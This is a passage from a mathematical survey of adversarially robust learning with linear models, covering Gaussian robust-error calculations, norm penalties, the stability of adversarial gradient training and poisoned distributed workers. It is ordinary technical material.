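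RLM with a linear predictor and the hinge or logistic loss runs in time polynomial in d, 1/r and 1/α. Therefore, if the exponential time hypothesis holds, no convex surrogate can keep its error within a constant factor of the best robust error on every distribution. For the hinge loss, the known worst-case factor is of order 1/r. The ramp loss would remove the gap between the loss and the number of mistakes, but minimising it is intractable.

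## Exact error calculations in high-dimensional models

The lower bounds in the previous section use distributions chosen to make the learner fail, and the earlier guarantees have to hold for every distribution, so neither gives the robust error of regularised loss minimisation (RLM) on ordinary data. If the distribution is known, one can often calculate that error instead of bounding it. Many of these calculations let the sample size m and the dimension d go to infinity at a fixed ratio m/d. Random fluctuations then average out, and a few numbers describe everything relevant about the learned w. However, the conclusions may hold only for the assumed distribution, which is usually Gaussian.

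### Two Gaussian classes and the √d gap

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) considers two equally likely classes. An input with label y is Gaussian with mean yθ and standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size, and σ is a small constant times d^(1/4). A single feature gives almost no information about the label, but all d together nearly determine it.

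The learner sets w to the average of yx over the training set. When λ is large, RLM with the hinge loss gives the same w up to scale. With one clean example, w has length about σ√d and w·θ is about d. The margin on a new example then has mean d and standard deviation σ‖w‖, or about σ²√d. The mean is √d/σ² standard deviations above zero. This ratio is a constant, and a small enough σ makes it as large as needed, so one example is enough for a clean error of 1% in any dimension.

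A maximum-norm adversary of radius r subtracts r‖w‖₁ from the margin. After m examples, each weight contains noise with standard deviation σ/√m. As long as this noise is larger than the signal, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8dσ/√m. The adversary therefore subtracts more than the mean margin, d, unless m is at least about 0.64r²σ², which is of order r²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that m of this order is also sufficient for r up to ¼.

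The table gives approximate errors of the averaging rule for d = 10,000, σ = 6, r = 0.5 and a θ whose coordinates are all 1. Using θ itself as the weight vector would give a robust error of practically zero.

| Training examples | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | below 0.001% | 80% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 14% |
| 15 | below 0.001% | 1% |

No other algorithm can do much better. To prove this, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ at random from a standard Gaussian. Let v be the best guess for θ given the training sample. A new example is then Gaussian around v if positive and around −v if negative. If no coordinate of v exceeds r in size, the adversary can shift positive examples by −v and negative ones by v. Both classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier has robust error at least ½. The coordinates of v have standard deviation √(m/(σ² +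 m)), and the largest is about √(2 log d) times that. The attack therefore works as long as m is below roughly r²σ²/(2 log d), which is of order r²√d/log d.

The gap also occurs with a Euclidean adversary of radius r√d, which can make every perturbation that the maximum-norm adversary can. The same proof then requires only that v have length at most r√d, which removes the logarithm.

These results are consistent with the dimension-free bound for the robust hinge loss, which grows with B²R². Inputs have length R of about σ√d, and a weight vector needs norm B of about 1/√d to give typical margins of 1. B²R² is therefore about σ², which is of order √d, with or without an adversary. The bound is about right for robust learning but far too pessimistic for clean learning. Schmidt and colleagues make a similar point about standard margin bounds, although their figure of d^(1/4) is the unsquared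 ratio of R to the margin.

These results depend on the Gaussian distribution, but they don't require m to grow in proportion to d. In a second model by the same authors, every feature is 1 or −1 and agrees with its class with probability ½ + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4). As in the Gaussian model, one example is enough on clean data, and linear classifiers need about √d examples, up to logarithmic factors, for robustness at radii comparable to τ. But here only linear learners need the extra data, because rounding each feature to 1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and a learner that rounds first needs only one example for robustness too. The Gaussian lower bound could also fail for a learner with good prior information about θ, because the proof averages over all possible values of θ.

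### When more data widens the gap to the standard model

An adversarially trained model usually does worse on clean data than a standard one. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) show in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* that more data may not close this gap. They use two Gaussian classes, maximum-norm perturbations and the linear loss −y w·x, with every weight between −W and W.

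Under this loss the learner sets each weight separately. Let u be the average of y times a feature over the m training examples, so that u has mean μ > 0 and variance σ²/m. Standard training sets the weight to W if u is positive and to −W if it is negative. Adversarial training does this only if |u| exceeds r, and otherwise sets the weight to 0. The table gives the expected value of y w·x on clean test data (higher is better) for one feature with μ = 1, σ = 2 and W = 1.

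| Training examples | Standard | Adversarial, r = 0.9 | Adversarial, r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

At r = 0.9, the gap grows from 0.03 to 0.39 and then shrinks. Both models improve throughout, but the standard one improves much sooner. Chen and colleagues prove that for r < μ the gap keeps growing until m is of order (σ/μ)² log(1/(1 − r/μ)), so the growing phase becomes arbitrarily long as r approaches μ. For r > μ the gap keeps growing towards a limit of Wμ for each feature. Chen and colleagues give the limit as 2Wμ, but that would require a weight of −W, whereas the weight that minimises the robust loss is 0.

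At r = 1.1, more data eventually harms the adversarially trained model's clean performance. The adversary can reverse the sign of the feature's average contribution, so the best robust weight is 0, and the learner finds this weight more reliably with more data. The model's robust loss falls with every added example at every radius.

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, study the clean loss of the adversarially trained model directly. They also claim a "medium" regime, with r slightly below μ, in which clean loss falls, rises and falls again as data accumulate. This doesn't follow from their definitions. The clean reward is Wμ[P(u > r) − P(u < −r)], and when r < μ, more data raises the first probability and lowers the second, so clean loss should only fall. The rise appears if the weight is given the wrong sign, instead of 0, whenever |u| < r.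 The same error would explain the doubled limit in the other paper.

Min and colleagues prove a similar result for the 0-1 loss in a model with a step-shaped decision boundary. At each of N positions along a line, a positive point lies at height μ and a negative one at −μ. The learner starts from a boundary at height zero, which makes no clean mistakes. If r is above 2μ, a positive example pushes the boundary at its position below the negative point there, and the learner then misclassifies that point. More data also hurt clean performance in their simulations with support vector machines and linear regression.

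The calculation for the linear loss is exact for every m and d, and the Gaussian assumption matters little. Chen and colleagues find the same overall trend with binary features, except that the gap oscillates as m grows. The choice of loss matters more. The linear loss decreases without limit as the margin grows, so each weight is always at one extreme or at 0, whereas the hinge loss stops decreasing once the margin reaches 1.

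### The price of robustness in Gaussian regression

For squared loss and Gaussian data, the trade-off between clean and robust error follows from one formula. Let C be the expected squared error of w on clean inputs. If the errors are Gaussian with mean zero, their average size is √(2/π) times √C, or about 0.80√C. For a Euclidean adversary, the earlier expansion of the robust squared loss becomes

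C + 1.60 r‖w‖√C + r²‖w‖².

In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) uses half this quantity. Min and colleagues note that Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani precisely characterised the trade-off in linear regression in 2020.

Only C and ‖w‖ appear in the formula, and the robust loss increases with both. The best robust w must therefore have the smallest C of all vectors of its length, so it is a ridge regression solution for some penalty. Varying that penalty traces the whole trade-off.

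If the responses contain noise, minimising the robust loss sacrifices some clean accuracy at every radius r > 0. The clean loss C is smallest at the true weights w*, so shrinking w* slightly raises C only to second order but reduces ‖w‖ to first order. Suppose ‖w*‖ = 1, the features are independent with variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and r = 0.5. Halving the true weights then lowers the robust loss from 2.05 to 1.76 and raises the clean loss from 1 to 1.25.

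Without noise, C is zero at w*, and √C has a kink there, so w* still minimises the robust loss when r is small. For independent features of variance 1, Sabelli's thresholds are √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. Up to r = 0.80, w* minimises both losses, so there is no trade-off. From r = 1.25, the best robust predictor is w = 0. At r = 1, the best robust predictor is w*/2, with a robust loss of 0.90‖w*‖², compared with ‖w*‖² for both w* and 0.

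Features with little variance make the trade-off begin much earlier. If half of ‖w*‖² lies on features with variance 1 and the other half on features with variance 0.01, the lower threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.11. The second group contributes little to the predictions, but the adversary can exploit its weights as easily as the first group's.

These formulas hold for any fixed w, whatever m and d are. But the factor 0.80, which is the ratio of the mean absolute error to the root mean square error, relies on the data being Gaussian. For other distributions the ratio can be anything up to 1 and may vary with w. If it does vary, C and ‖w‖ no longer determine the robust loss.

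### Why a penalty can help without noise

Donhauser and colleagues showed in 2021 that a penalty or early stopping can improve robust error even when the training data contain no noise, whereas textbooks usually justify a penalty as protection against fitting noise. A short calculation for ridge regression on clean training data shows how the improvement arises.

Suppose d exceeds m, the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, and every response equals w*·x, with ‖w*‖ = 1. Suppose also that perturbations must be orthogonal to w*, so they never change the true response and w* has robust loss 0. The formula above then holds with ‖w‖ replaced by the length of the part of w orthogonal to w*.

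Without a penalty, ridge regression becomes the minimum-norm interpolator, which is the projection of w* onto the span of the training inputs. This projection has a part orthogonal to w* that the adversary can use. A small penalty λ shrinks the projection, which shortens the orthogonal part by an amount of order λ but raises C only by order λ², because the projection is the closest point to w* in that span. At every positive radius, some positive penalty is therefore better than none. Gradient descent started from zero has the same effect if it is stopped late but before it converges.

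The benefit can be calculated for Gaussian features when m and d grow with m = d/2. The interpolator has a clean loss of 0.50. At r = 0.7, its robust loss is 1.02, worse than the 1.00 from always predicting zero. The best ridge penalty lowers the robust loss to 0.93 but raises the clean loss to about 0.59. Adversarial training at a small radius would not give this improvement, because it returns the same interpolator.

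The benefit disappears when m is at least d, since least squares then recovers w* exactly. The first-order argument holds for any m below d, so the assumption that m and d grow in proportion is needed only for the numerical values. The assumption of uncorrelated features matters more, because with correlated features the projection need not have the smallest C in its space, and a small penalty can raise or lower C by an amount of order λ.

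### Which norm to penalise

In classification the adversary reduces every margin by r‖w‖*, where ‖·‖* is the dual of the perturbation norm, which suggests penalising ‖w‖* instead of the Euclidean norm. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculate when this lowers the robust error. In their model, each input x has d independent standard Gaussian features. The label is the sign of w*·x, possibly with noise, where w* is a hidden weight vector with independent random coordinates. The learner minimises a convex robust loss plus λΣ|wⱼ|^p, where p = 1 penalises the sum of absolute weights and p = 2 gives the squared Euclidean penalty.

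The sample size grows in proportion to d. The radius r is scaled so that the amount by which the adversary reduces a margin stays comparable to the margin's typical size. For a maximum-norm adversary, this means r = s/√d for a fixed s, because ‖w‖₁ can be √d times the Euclidean norm of w.

In this limit, solving a small system of equations gives the error of the learned w. The inputs are the ratio m/d, the loss, the label noise, the distribution of the coordinates of w*, the penalty and its strength λ, and the norm and radius of the attack. The error depends on three of the outputs: the learned w's inner product with w*, its Euclidean length and its dual norm. One half of the system depends on the loss and the label noise, and the other half on the penalty and the dual norm. The equations have no closed-form solution, but repeated substitution solves them quickly. Simulations with d = 1,000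 agreed with the predicted errors.

The three numbers determine the robust error, which is the sum of the clean error and the "boundary error". The clean error depends only on the angle between w and w*, and without noise it equals that angle divided by 180 degrees. The boundary error is the share of inputs that w classifies correctly but the adversary can push across the boundary. The adversary can push an input across if its distance from the boundary is below r‖w‖*/‖w‖.

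For example, at an angle of 45 degrees the clean error is 25%. Against a maximum-norm adversary with s = 0.2, a classifier whose weights all have equal size has a reach of 0.2 and a robust error of 33.6%. If only 1% of the weights are nonzero and these are equal in size, the reach is 0.02 and the robust error is 25.8%. Two classifiers with the same clean error can therefore differ by almost eight percentage points in robust error.

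Vilucchio and colleagues compare penalties with p = 1, 2 and 3 against maximum-norm attacks, each with its best λ. The p = 1 penalty, which uses the dual norm ‖w‖₁, gives the lowest robust error when data are scarce, and its lead over the Euclidean penalty is clearest at small m/d and large s. The advantage comes from the boundary error, which goes to zero as m/d → 0 only when p = 1. A solution with this penalty needs at most m nonzero weights, so its ‖w‖₁ is at most √m times its Euclidean norm, and the adversary can move a point towards the decision boundary by at most s√(m/d).

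At very small m/d, however, no penalty produces a useful classifier. Clean error is close to 50%, and p = 1 can at best match the robust error of a constant prediction. The comparison at m = d is more relevant to practice. There, the best p moves smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the attack gets stronger, and an intermediate value beats both for a range of radii. The Euclidean penalty remains the better choice when the attack is weak.

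A second set of calculations measures the size of a perturbation δ by √(δ·Mδ), where the matrix M lets the adversary perturb the input further in some directions than in others. The dual-norm penalty is then w·M⁻¹w, which is large for weights in those directions. This penalty gave the lowest robust error in the experiments, and its advantage over other penalties grew with the perturbation radius.

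Vilucchio and colleagues explain this ranking with a Rademacher bound that, unlike the exact equations, holds for any distribution. For weights with w·Aw ≤ W², where A and M have the same eigenvectors, the complexity is at most

(W/√m)(max √(xᵢ·A⁻¹xᵢ) + (r/2) max 1/√(aⱼμⱼ)),

where aⱼ and μⱼ are matching eigenvalues of A and M. The second maximum is 1 for the dual choice A = M⁻¹. If the smallest eigenvalue of M is 0.01, it is 10 for the Euclidean penalty.

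The earlier reservations about Rademacher bounds apply here too. Changing the penalty also changes W, and for the hinge and logistic losses the adversary's term does not increase the number of examples needed. The exact equations are better evidence for the dual norm because they give the robust error itself.

The evidence is also narrower because the learner uses the λ that minimises the true robust error, which in practice one has to estimate from held-out data. The preference for p = 2 under weak attacks comes from the Gaussian model, and a sparse w* would favour p = 1 even on clean data. Vilucchio and colleagues cite other work suggesting that Gaussian predictions often hold for other high-dimensional data, but their theorems do not prove this for adversarial training.

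### Exact dynamics of stochastic gradient descent

Sabelli follows stochastic gradient descent step by step under Euclidean adversarial training, whereas the calculations above mostly concern the minimiser of a training objective. Each step uses one fresh example and its worst perturbation, and the number of steps grows in proportion to d. The inputs come from one or two Gaussian classes, whose covariance matrices must have the same eigenvectors. Sabelli proves that the robust loss then follows the solution of a system of differential equations, with a deviation that shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d.

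For squared loss and a single Gaussian class, the average step is a step of ridge regression in which both the step size and the penalty keep changing. Both depend on q = ‖w‖/√C, the length of the weights relative to the root-mean-square error. The adversary multiplies the step size by 1 + 0.80rq and adds a penalty ½κ‖w‖² to the loss ½C, where

κ = (r² + 0.80r/q)/(1 + 0.80rq).

For r = 0.5 this gives:

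| q | Step size multiplied by | Penalty strength κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 4.08 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 4.99 | 0.06 |

As in the earlier analysis of linear regression, shrinkage is strong while the model fits badly and weak once it fits well. The steps also grow as the fit improves. Ordinary gradient descent without an adversary, using this schedule of step sizes and penalties, follows nearly the same path as training with one. The two paths differ only in a small part of the random noise, proportional to r².

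If q converges, the average of w converges to the ridge solution for the corresponding κ. This solution leaves the true weights nearly unchanged in directions where the input variance is much larger than κ, and shrinks them most of the way to zero where the variance is much smaller. An equation involving the step size, the radius, the covariance and w* determines the final q. Sabelli proves that q stays within fixed bounds, but only simulations support its convergence. As the step size goes to zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimiser of the robust loss.

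The step size also matters more than in ordinary least squares. Without noise or an adversary, any constant step size below a known threshold moves w steadily closer to w*. Under attack, no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the robust minimiser, because individual examples still have nonzero gradients at the minimiser and a constant step keeps moving w around it.

Sabelli compares two idealised rules for adapting the step size. Exact line search picks the step that lowers the robust loss most, and the Polyak rule picks the one that brings w closest to the robust minimiser. When the input variance differs greatly between directions, line search can take much smaller steps than the Polyak rule. A stronger adversary reduces this difference, because a large κ evens out the curvature. Neither rule is practical as it stands, since both require knowledge of the data distribution.

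The closed forms for the step size and κ depend on Gaussian data, and the convergence to a deterministic path depends on large d. Every step uses a fresh example, so w cannot fit noise in a fixed training set. The results therefore do not cover the interpolating solutions that adversarial training can produce when d exceeds m.

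## Convergence and stability of gradient training

The stability guarantee for regularised loss minimisation (RLM) applies to the exact minimiser of the penalised loss, but training software takes T gradient steps and returns the resulting w. This difference can matter for a robust loss because the adversary adds kinks to the loss, which slow gradient methods and can make their output more sensitive to individual examples.

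By strong convexity, if the returned w has a penalised training loss within ε of the minimum, it lies within √(ε/λ) of the minimiser, so its expected loss is at most ρ√(ε/λ) higher than the minimiser's. With the λ from the clean theorem, keeping this bound on the increase below α requires ε ≤ α³/(2ρ²B²), which is much smaller than α. On a loss with kinks, subgradient descent (gradient descent that uses any valid slope at a kink) has an error of order ρ²/(λT) after T steps, so it needs on the order of ρ⁴B⁴/α⁴ steps. This is of order m², and m² is 6.4 billion for 80,000 examples.

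For linear predictors, a training error of order α is enough, because the Rademacher bounds hold simultaneously for every w of norm at most B. For general convex losses, one has to study the stability of the gradient steps themselves.

### Why smooth steps keep two runs together

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, introduced the standard argument. Run stochastic gradient descent on two samples that differ in one example, with the same random choices, and call the two current weight vectors w and v. Suppose both runs take a step of size s on the same example, and let g be the difference between their gradients. For a convex β-smooth loss, g·(w − v) ≥ ‖g‖²/β. The squared distance after the step is therefore

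‖w − v‖² − 2s g·(w − v) + s²‖g‖² ≤ ‖w − v‖² − s(2/β − s)‖g‖².

If s ≤ 2/β, a step on the same example is non-expansive, meaning it does not increase the distance between the two runs. The distance can grow only when the runs draw the replaced example, which happens with probability 1/m at each step and adds at most 2sρ. After T steps, the expected distance is at most 2sρT/m, and the expected difference in loss on any example is at most 2sρ²T/m. For one pass (T = m) with s = B/(ρ√m), the bound on the loss difference is 2ρB/√m, the same rate as RLM.

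### What the maximum over perturbations changes

Under adversarial perturbation, a gradient step on the same example can move two runs further apart, even in a model with a single weight. For an example with x = 0, the robust logistic loss is log(1 + exp(r|w|)). With perturbation radius r = 0.5, its slope near zero is about 0.25 for positive w and −0.25 for negative w. A step of size s = 1 therefore takes two runs from w = 0.01 and w = −0.01 to about −0.24 and 0.24, increasing the distance between them from 0.02 to 0.48. The clean logistic loss is smooth, but the worst perturbation reverses when w changes sign, so the slope of the robust loss jumps at w = 0.

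Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, found how bad this can get for any convex ρ-Lipschitz loss. Without smoothness one still has g·(w − v) ≥ 0 and ‖g‖ ≤ 2ρ, so a step on a shared example adds at most 4s²ρ² to the squared distance. After T steps the distance is at most of order

sρ√T + sρT/m.

There is also a matching lower bound. The construction uses a loss that is the maximum of many linear functions, all tied at the starting point. One example adds a tiny drift that breaks the tie, and each later step then moves along a new coordinate. After T perpendicular steps of length about s, the iterate is about s√T from the starting point, whereas without that example it never moves. The construction requires a dimension of at least min{T, 1/s²} when ρ = 1.

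A single pass of T = m steps usually uses a step size s of about 1/√m, which makes s√T about 1, so the stability bound is useless. In *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) extend the upper bound to adversarial training and show that two runs on training sets differing in one example can separate at the same rate even when the clean loss is smooth. Taking m² steps of size m^(−3/2) reduces both the optimisation error and the stability term to order 1/√m. They call this choice impractical.

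Neither bound depends on the radius r, although at r = 0 the smooth argument applies and the √T term should vanish. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, bring the radius in. They assume that the clean loss is convex, ρ-Lipschitz and β-smooth in w, and that its gradient in w changes by at most K per unit change of the input. The worst inputs for w and for v both lie within r of x, so they are at most 2r apart. The gradients of the robust loss at w and v therefore differ by at most β‖w − v‖ + 2Kr. With s ≤ 1/β, a step on a shared example increases the distance by at most 2Krs, and the expected gap between test and training robust loss is at most

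2ρKr·sT + 2ρ²·sT/m.

The second term is the clean bound. The first is new, grows with both the radius and the number of steps, and does not shrink with more data. Xiao and colleagues propose that it explains robust overfitting, in which a neural network's robust test accuracy falls late in training while its robust training accuracy keeps rising. If the new term is real, stopping early is best, but even then their bound on excess risk has a floor of order B√(ρKr), however large the sample.

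### Is the growth real?

The lower bound that Xiao and colleagues prove is of order Krs√T + sρT/m, so their upper bound is too high by a factor of up to √T. Their own intermediate result closes the gap. It states that g·(w − v) ≥ (‖g‖ − 2Kr)²/β whenever ‖g‖ exceeds 2Kr. Putting this into the formula for the squared distance, with s ≤ 1/β, shows that a step on a shared example adds at most

s²(‖g‖² − 2(‖g‖ − 2Kr)²) ≤ 8s²K²r².

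When ‖g‖ is at most 2Kr, the squared distance increases by at most 4s²K²r². The published proof bounds the increase in distance rather than squared distance, so its bound grows linearly in T. Adding the increases in squared distance instead gives a distance of at most 2√2·Krs√T from shared examples, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. This also removes the floor, because a learner can take many small steps to keep s√T small while making sT large.

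For linear predictors, even the sharper bound is far too loose. With the logistic loss, inputs of norm at most 1, weights of norm at most 10, Euclidean perturbations with r = 0.1, and one pass over 80,000 examples with s = 0.03, ρ is 1.1 and K is at most 3.75. The extra term of Xiao and colleagues is then about 2,000 and the sharper version is about 10, although the loss at w = 0 is only 0.69. The uniform-convergence argument given earlier limits the gap to 0.14 for every radius and every number of steps as long as ‖w‖ stays below 10, so longer training can widen the gap of a linear model only by increasing ‖w‖.

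Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, tested the prediction on logistic regression. Ten agents with 10 examples each took adversarial gradient steps on their own data and averaged their weights with their neighbours'. The bound for this scheme is Xiao and colleagues' bound with m replaced by the agents' total sample size. The measured gap grew with both r and T. It was smaller in well-connected networks than among isolated agents, which the bound does not predict.

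The experiment's results fit both explanations. It had 200 features and 100 training examples. The experimenters flipped a tenth of the labels to avoid linear separability, but with fewer Gaussian points than dimensions, every labelling of the training set is separable. The weights can therefore keep growing during training, at least at small radii, and larger weights widen the gap whether or not the runs are unstable.

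Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, replace the worst case over samples with an average over the distribution. Their bound for a single pass depends on the variance of the gradients and on how much worse the starting point is than the optimum. These quantities improve only the terms that shrink with m, so the term proportional to Kr·sT remains. The bound helps to interpret one kind of poisoning, in which small changes to the training inputs make adversarial training fail on clean data. Such changes can lower the robust loss on the poisoned distribution, which shrinks the gap measured on that distribution. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the model will do well on clean test inputs.

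*Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* bases its bounds on how far the attack can move nearby inputs or models apart. It attributes robust overfitting to the sign function in projected gradient descent, a common attack. For a linear model, the worst-case perturbation within maximum-norm radius r also depends on the signs of the weights, so even a tiny change that flips a weight's sign shifts the perturbation by 2r in that coordinate.

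### Noise, proximal steps and the penalty

To keep the iterates away from kinks, Xing and colleagues add Gaussian noise to both the weights and the inputs before computing each attack and gradient. For linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss with Gaussian inputs, they prove that the noisy iterates avoid the kinks with high probability, which improves the stability bound. They also show that an inaccurate attack adds a term to the bound proportional to the attack error times sT. Linear models avoid this term because the worst perturbation has a closed form.

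Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, split the problem in two. They introduce a second vector u and minimise

average robust loss + (p/2)‖w − u‖²

over both w and u. With u fixed at zero this is RLM with λ = p/2, so replacing one example moves the minimising w by at most 2ρ/(pm), kinks or no kinks. The minimum over w is in turn a smooth convex function of u, and gradient steps on u are non-expansive. The algorithm alternates between solving for w and moving u towards the solution. After T moves of size s the gap is of order ρ²sT/m, with no term in r.

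The guarantee requires each inner solution to be within order 1/(pm) of the exact one. The paper claims no computational overhead, but the standard analysis of subgradient descent on a strongly convex loss only bounds the distance to the exact solution by order 1/√N after N steps. At that rate, each update of u would take about m² inner steps, so the claim depends on the inner solver converging much faster than its worst case.

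The table compares the bounds on the distance between two runs, without constants.

| Analysis | Training method | Distance after T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues | Gradient steps, smooth loss | sρT/m |
| Bassily and colleagues | Gradient steps, any convex Lipschitz loss | sρ√T + sρT/m |
| Xiao and colleagues (2022) | Gradient steps, robust loss | sKrT + sρT/m |
| Sharper recurrence above | Gradient steps, robust loss | sKr√T + sρT/m |
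| Xiao and colleagues (2024) | Inner minimisation, then a step on u | sρT/m |

The ordinary penalty λ‖w‖² also stops the growth. Its gradient is 2λw, so each step first multiplies the distance between the runs by 1 − 2λs. Differences from early steps fade, and the distance settles where the shrinkage balances the new increases. For strongly convex losses the 2022 paper gives a bound on the gap equivalent to

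ρKr/λ + ρ²/(λm),

which does not involve T. But the first term does not involve m either. The exact minimiser has no such term, so it must come from the gradient steps. The recurrence for the squared distance confirms this, since it replaces Kr/λ by about Kr√(2s/λ), which vanishes as the step size goes to zero.

Reducing the step size s lowers the bound but slows training. With λ = 0.0005 and the numbers used above, the bound is about 4.5 at s = 0.03 and 0.026 at s = 10⁻⁶. At the smaller step size, the effect of the starting point takes about a billion steps to fade.

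### Separable data without a penalty

Suppose some linear classifier gets every training example right under every allowed perturbation. The average robust logistic loss then has no minimiser, as described earlier. Without a penalty, gradient descent lengthens w for ever, but the direction of w can converge. On clean data it converges to the direction that maximises the smallest margin among vectors of length 1. Under attack the natural candidate is the w of length 1 that maximises

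γ = minᵢ (yᵢ w·xᵢ) − r‖w‖*.

For Euclidean perturbations, the term r‖w‖* equals r for every w of unit Euclidean norm, so the best direction is the same as on clean data. For maximum-norm perturbations, the term is r‖w‖₁, which favours vectors with a few large weights.

Charles, Rajput and colleagues analysed gradient training under this separability assumption in 2019, in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. A short calculation gives a rate for the loss. Compare the iterates with the vector of length ln(T)/γ in the best direction, whose robust loss is at most 1/T. The squared gradient of the robust logistic loss is never more than ρ² times the loss itself. With a step size of 1/ρ², the best of the first T iterates therefore has robust loss at most

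(2 + (ρ/γ)² ln²T)/T.

The direction converges much more slowly. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, report that Li, Fang and colleagues proved in 2020 that it converges to the best robust direction at a rate of 1/√(ln t) after t steps, for step sizes exponentially small in √d. Feng and Paudice improve the rate to ln ln t/ln t and allow any constant step size and maximum-norm perturbations.

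Their example with two positive points, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), and r = ¼ shows that this rate cannot be improved. The clean maximum-margin direction is (2, 1)/√5. Under attack the best direction is (1, 0), because the adversary can cancel the second feature of the first point. Once the second weight is positive, the first point therefore contributes nothing to its gradient. The second point keeps increasing that weight, but by smaller amounts as the loss falls. The first weight grows like 4 ln t and the second like 4 ln ln t. If the limiting formula is accurate after a million steps, the learned direction is still about 11 degrees from its limit.

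Large steps also lose the guarantee of fast convergence that they have on clean data. Feng and Paudice cite a 2024 result by Wu and colleagues that a step size proportional to the number of steps T reduces the clean logistic loss to about 1/T², after an initial period when it may rise and fall. Under maximum-norm attack, no convergence rate holds uniformly over data sets. For any r below 2 and any sufficiently large T, Feng and Paudice construct a data set on which the robust loss after T steps exceeds a constant that depends only on r, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss rises infinitely often.

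The data set is a single example with one feature equal to 2 and many features smaller than r. The best weight on each small feature is zero. Gradient steps overshoot zero in both directions, and together the overshoots reduce the margin by more than the first feature increases it. With r = 1 and T = 100, the construction has 1.6 billion small features.

This is consistent with the calculated rate of (ρ/γ)² ln²(T)/T, since ρ can be as large as R + r√d for a maximum-norm adversary. The √d term required no extra examples for linear predictors with the hinge or logistic loss, but it can increase the number of gradient steps needed. Suppose R = 1, B = 10 and α = 0.1. The standard bound for subgradient descent over ‖w‖ ≤ B is ρ²B²/α² steps, which gives 10,000 on clean data and 1.21 million against a maximum-norm adversary with r = 0.1 and d = 10,000.

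### The least-squares landscape

In linear regression with Euclidean perturbations, the average robust loss is the mean of (|yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + r‖w‖)². It is strictly convex almost everywhere, even with more features than examples. ‖w‖ is strictly below its chord between any two weight vectors that do not lie on the same ray from the origin, and so is every term of the average. On a single ray in direction u, the average fails to be strictly convex only where every term is constant, which requires u·xᵢ = r for every positive response and u·xᵢ = −r for every negative one.

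Such a flat stretch always begins at w = 0 and ends at length min|yᵢ|/r. The robust loss along it equals its value at zero, so the minimiser is unique unless w = 0 is itself a minimiser. Clean least squares with d > m, by contrast, has a flat subspace of minimisers.

A unique minimum can still be hard to reach if it lies at a kink. In the earlier example with one training point, the loss is (|1 − a| + r|a|)², and at r = 0.5 its slope is −0.5 just below a = 1 and 1.5 just above it. Gradient descent with a constant step size keeps jumping over this minimum, and it settles there only if the step size shrinks.

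The choice of optimiser matters even when the learner trains on clean data, because it determines which of the many exact fits training reaches. For squared loss on one example x with response 1, starting from w = 0, every gradient is a multiple of x, so ordinary gradient descent converges to x/‖x‖². AdaGrad divides each coordinate's step by the square root of the sum of that coordinate's past squared gradients. This cancels the size of each feature and leaves only its sign, so AdaGrad moves along sign(x) and, when it converges, ends at sign(x)/‖x‖₁.

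Both solutions fit the example exactly, but the adaptive one is never more robust. Its Euclidean norm is √d/‖x‖₁, compared with 1/‖x‖ for gradient descent, and its absolute weights sum to d/‖x‖₁, compared with ‖x‖₁/‖x‖². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the adaptive solution is at least as large in both norms. If x has one feature equal to 1 and 99 equal to 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 2.0 for gradient descent and 50.3 for AdaGrad. A maximum-norm adversary with r = 0.02 can then change the prediction by 0.04 for gradient descent and by 1.0 for AdaGrad. This calculation covers only training on a single example with weights starting from zero, and the comparison could go the other way on other data.

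### Poisoned data and Byzantine workers

Corrupted training data raises a similar question of stability when many machines share the work. Suppose a server trains a model using n workers, each with its own M examples. In every round, each worker sends a gradient, and the server combines the gradients to update the model. Up to f workers are poisoned or Byzantine. A poisoned worker follows the protocol, but an adversary has chosen its data in advance. A Byzantine worker may send any vector and may adapt it to everything the honest workers send.

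Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, study how much the trained model changes when one honest example changes. Their server averages the set of n − f gradients whose largest variance along any direction is smallest, a rule related to the filters described earlier. For convex smooth losses, poisoned data adds a term of order sρ²T · f/(n − f) to the stability bound.

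The poisoning rate comes from the steps at which the two runs select different workers. When they select the same workers, both take a gradient step on the same average loss, apart from the changed example, and that step is non-expansive. When they select different workers, the selections differ in at most f members. A poisoned worker still computes its gradient from the common loss, so every gradient has norm at most ρ, and the two averages differ by at most 2ρf/(n − f). Over T steps, these differences add up to a distance of at most 2sρT·f/(n − f) between the runs, plus the usual small term for the changed example.

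Byzantine vectors have no such length limit. For them Boudou and colleagues compare the server's output with the honest average, from which it can deviate by √κ times the spread of the honest gradients. The constant κ measures the quality of the aggregation rule, and no rule has κ below f/(n − 2f). Their upper bound on the change in loss is

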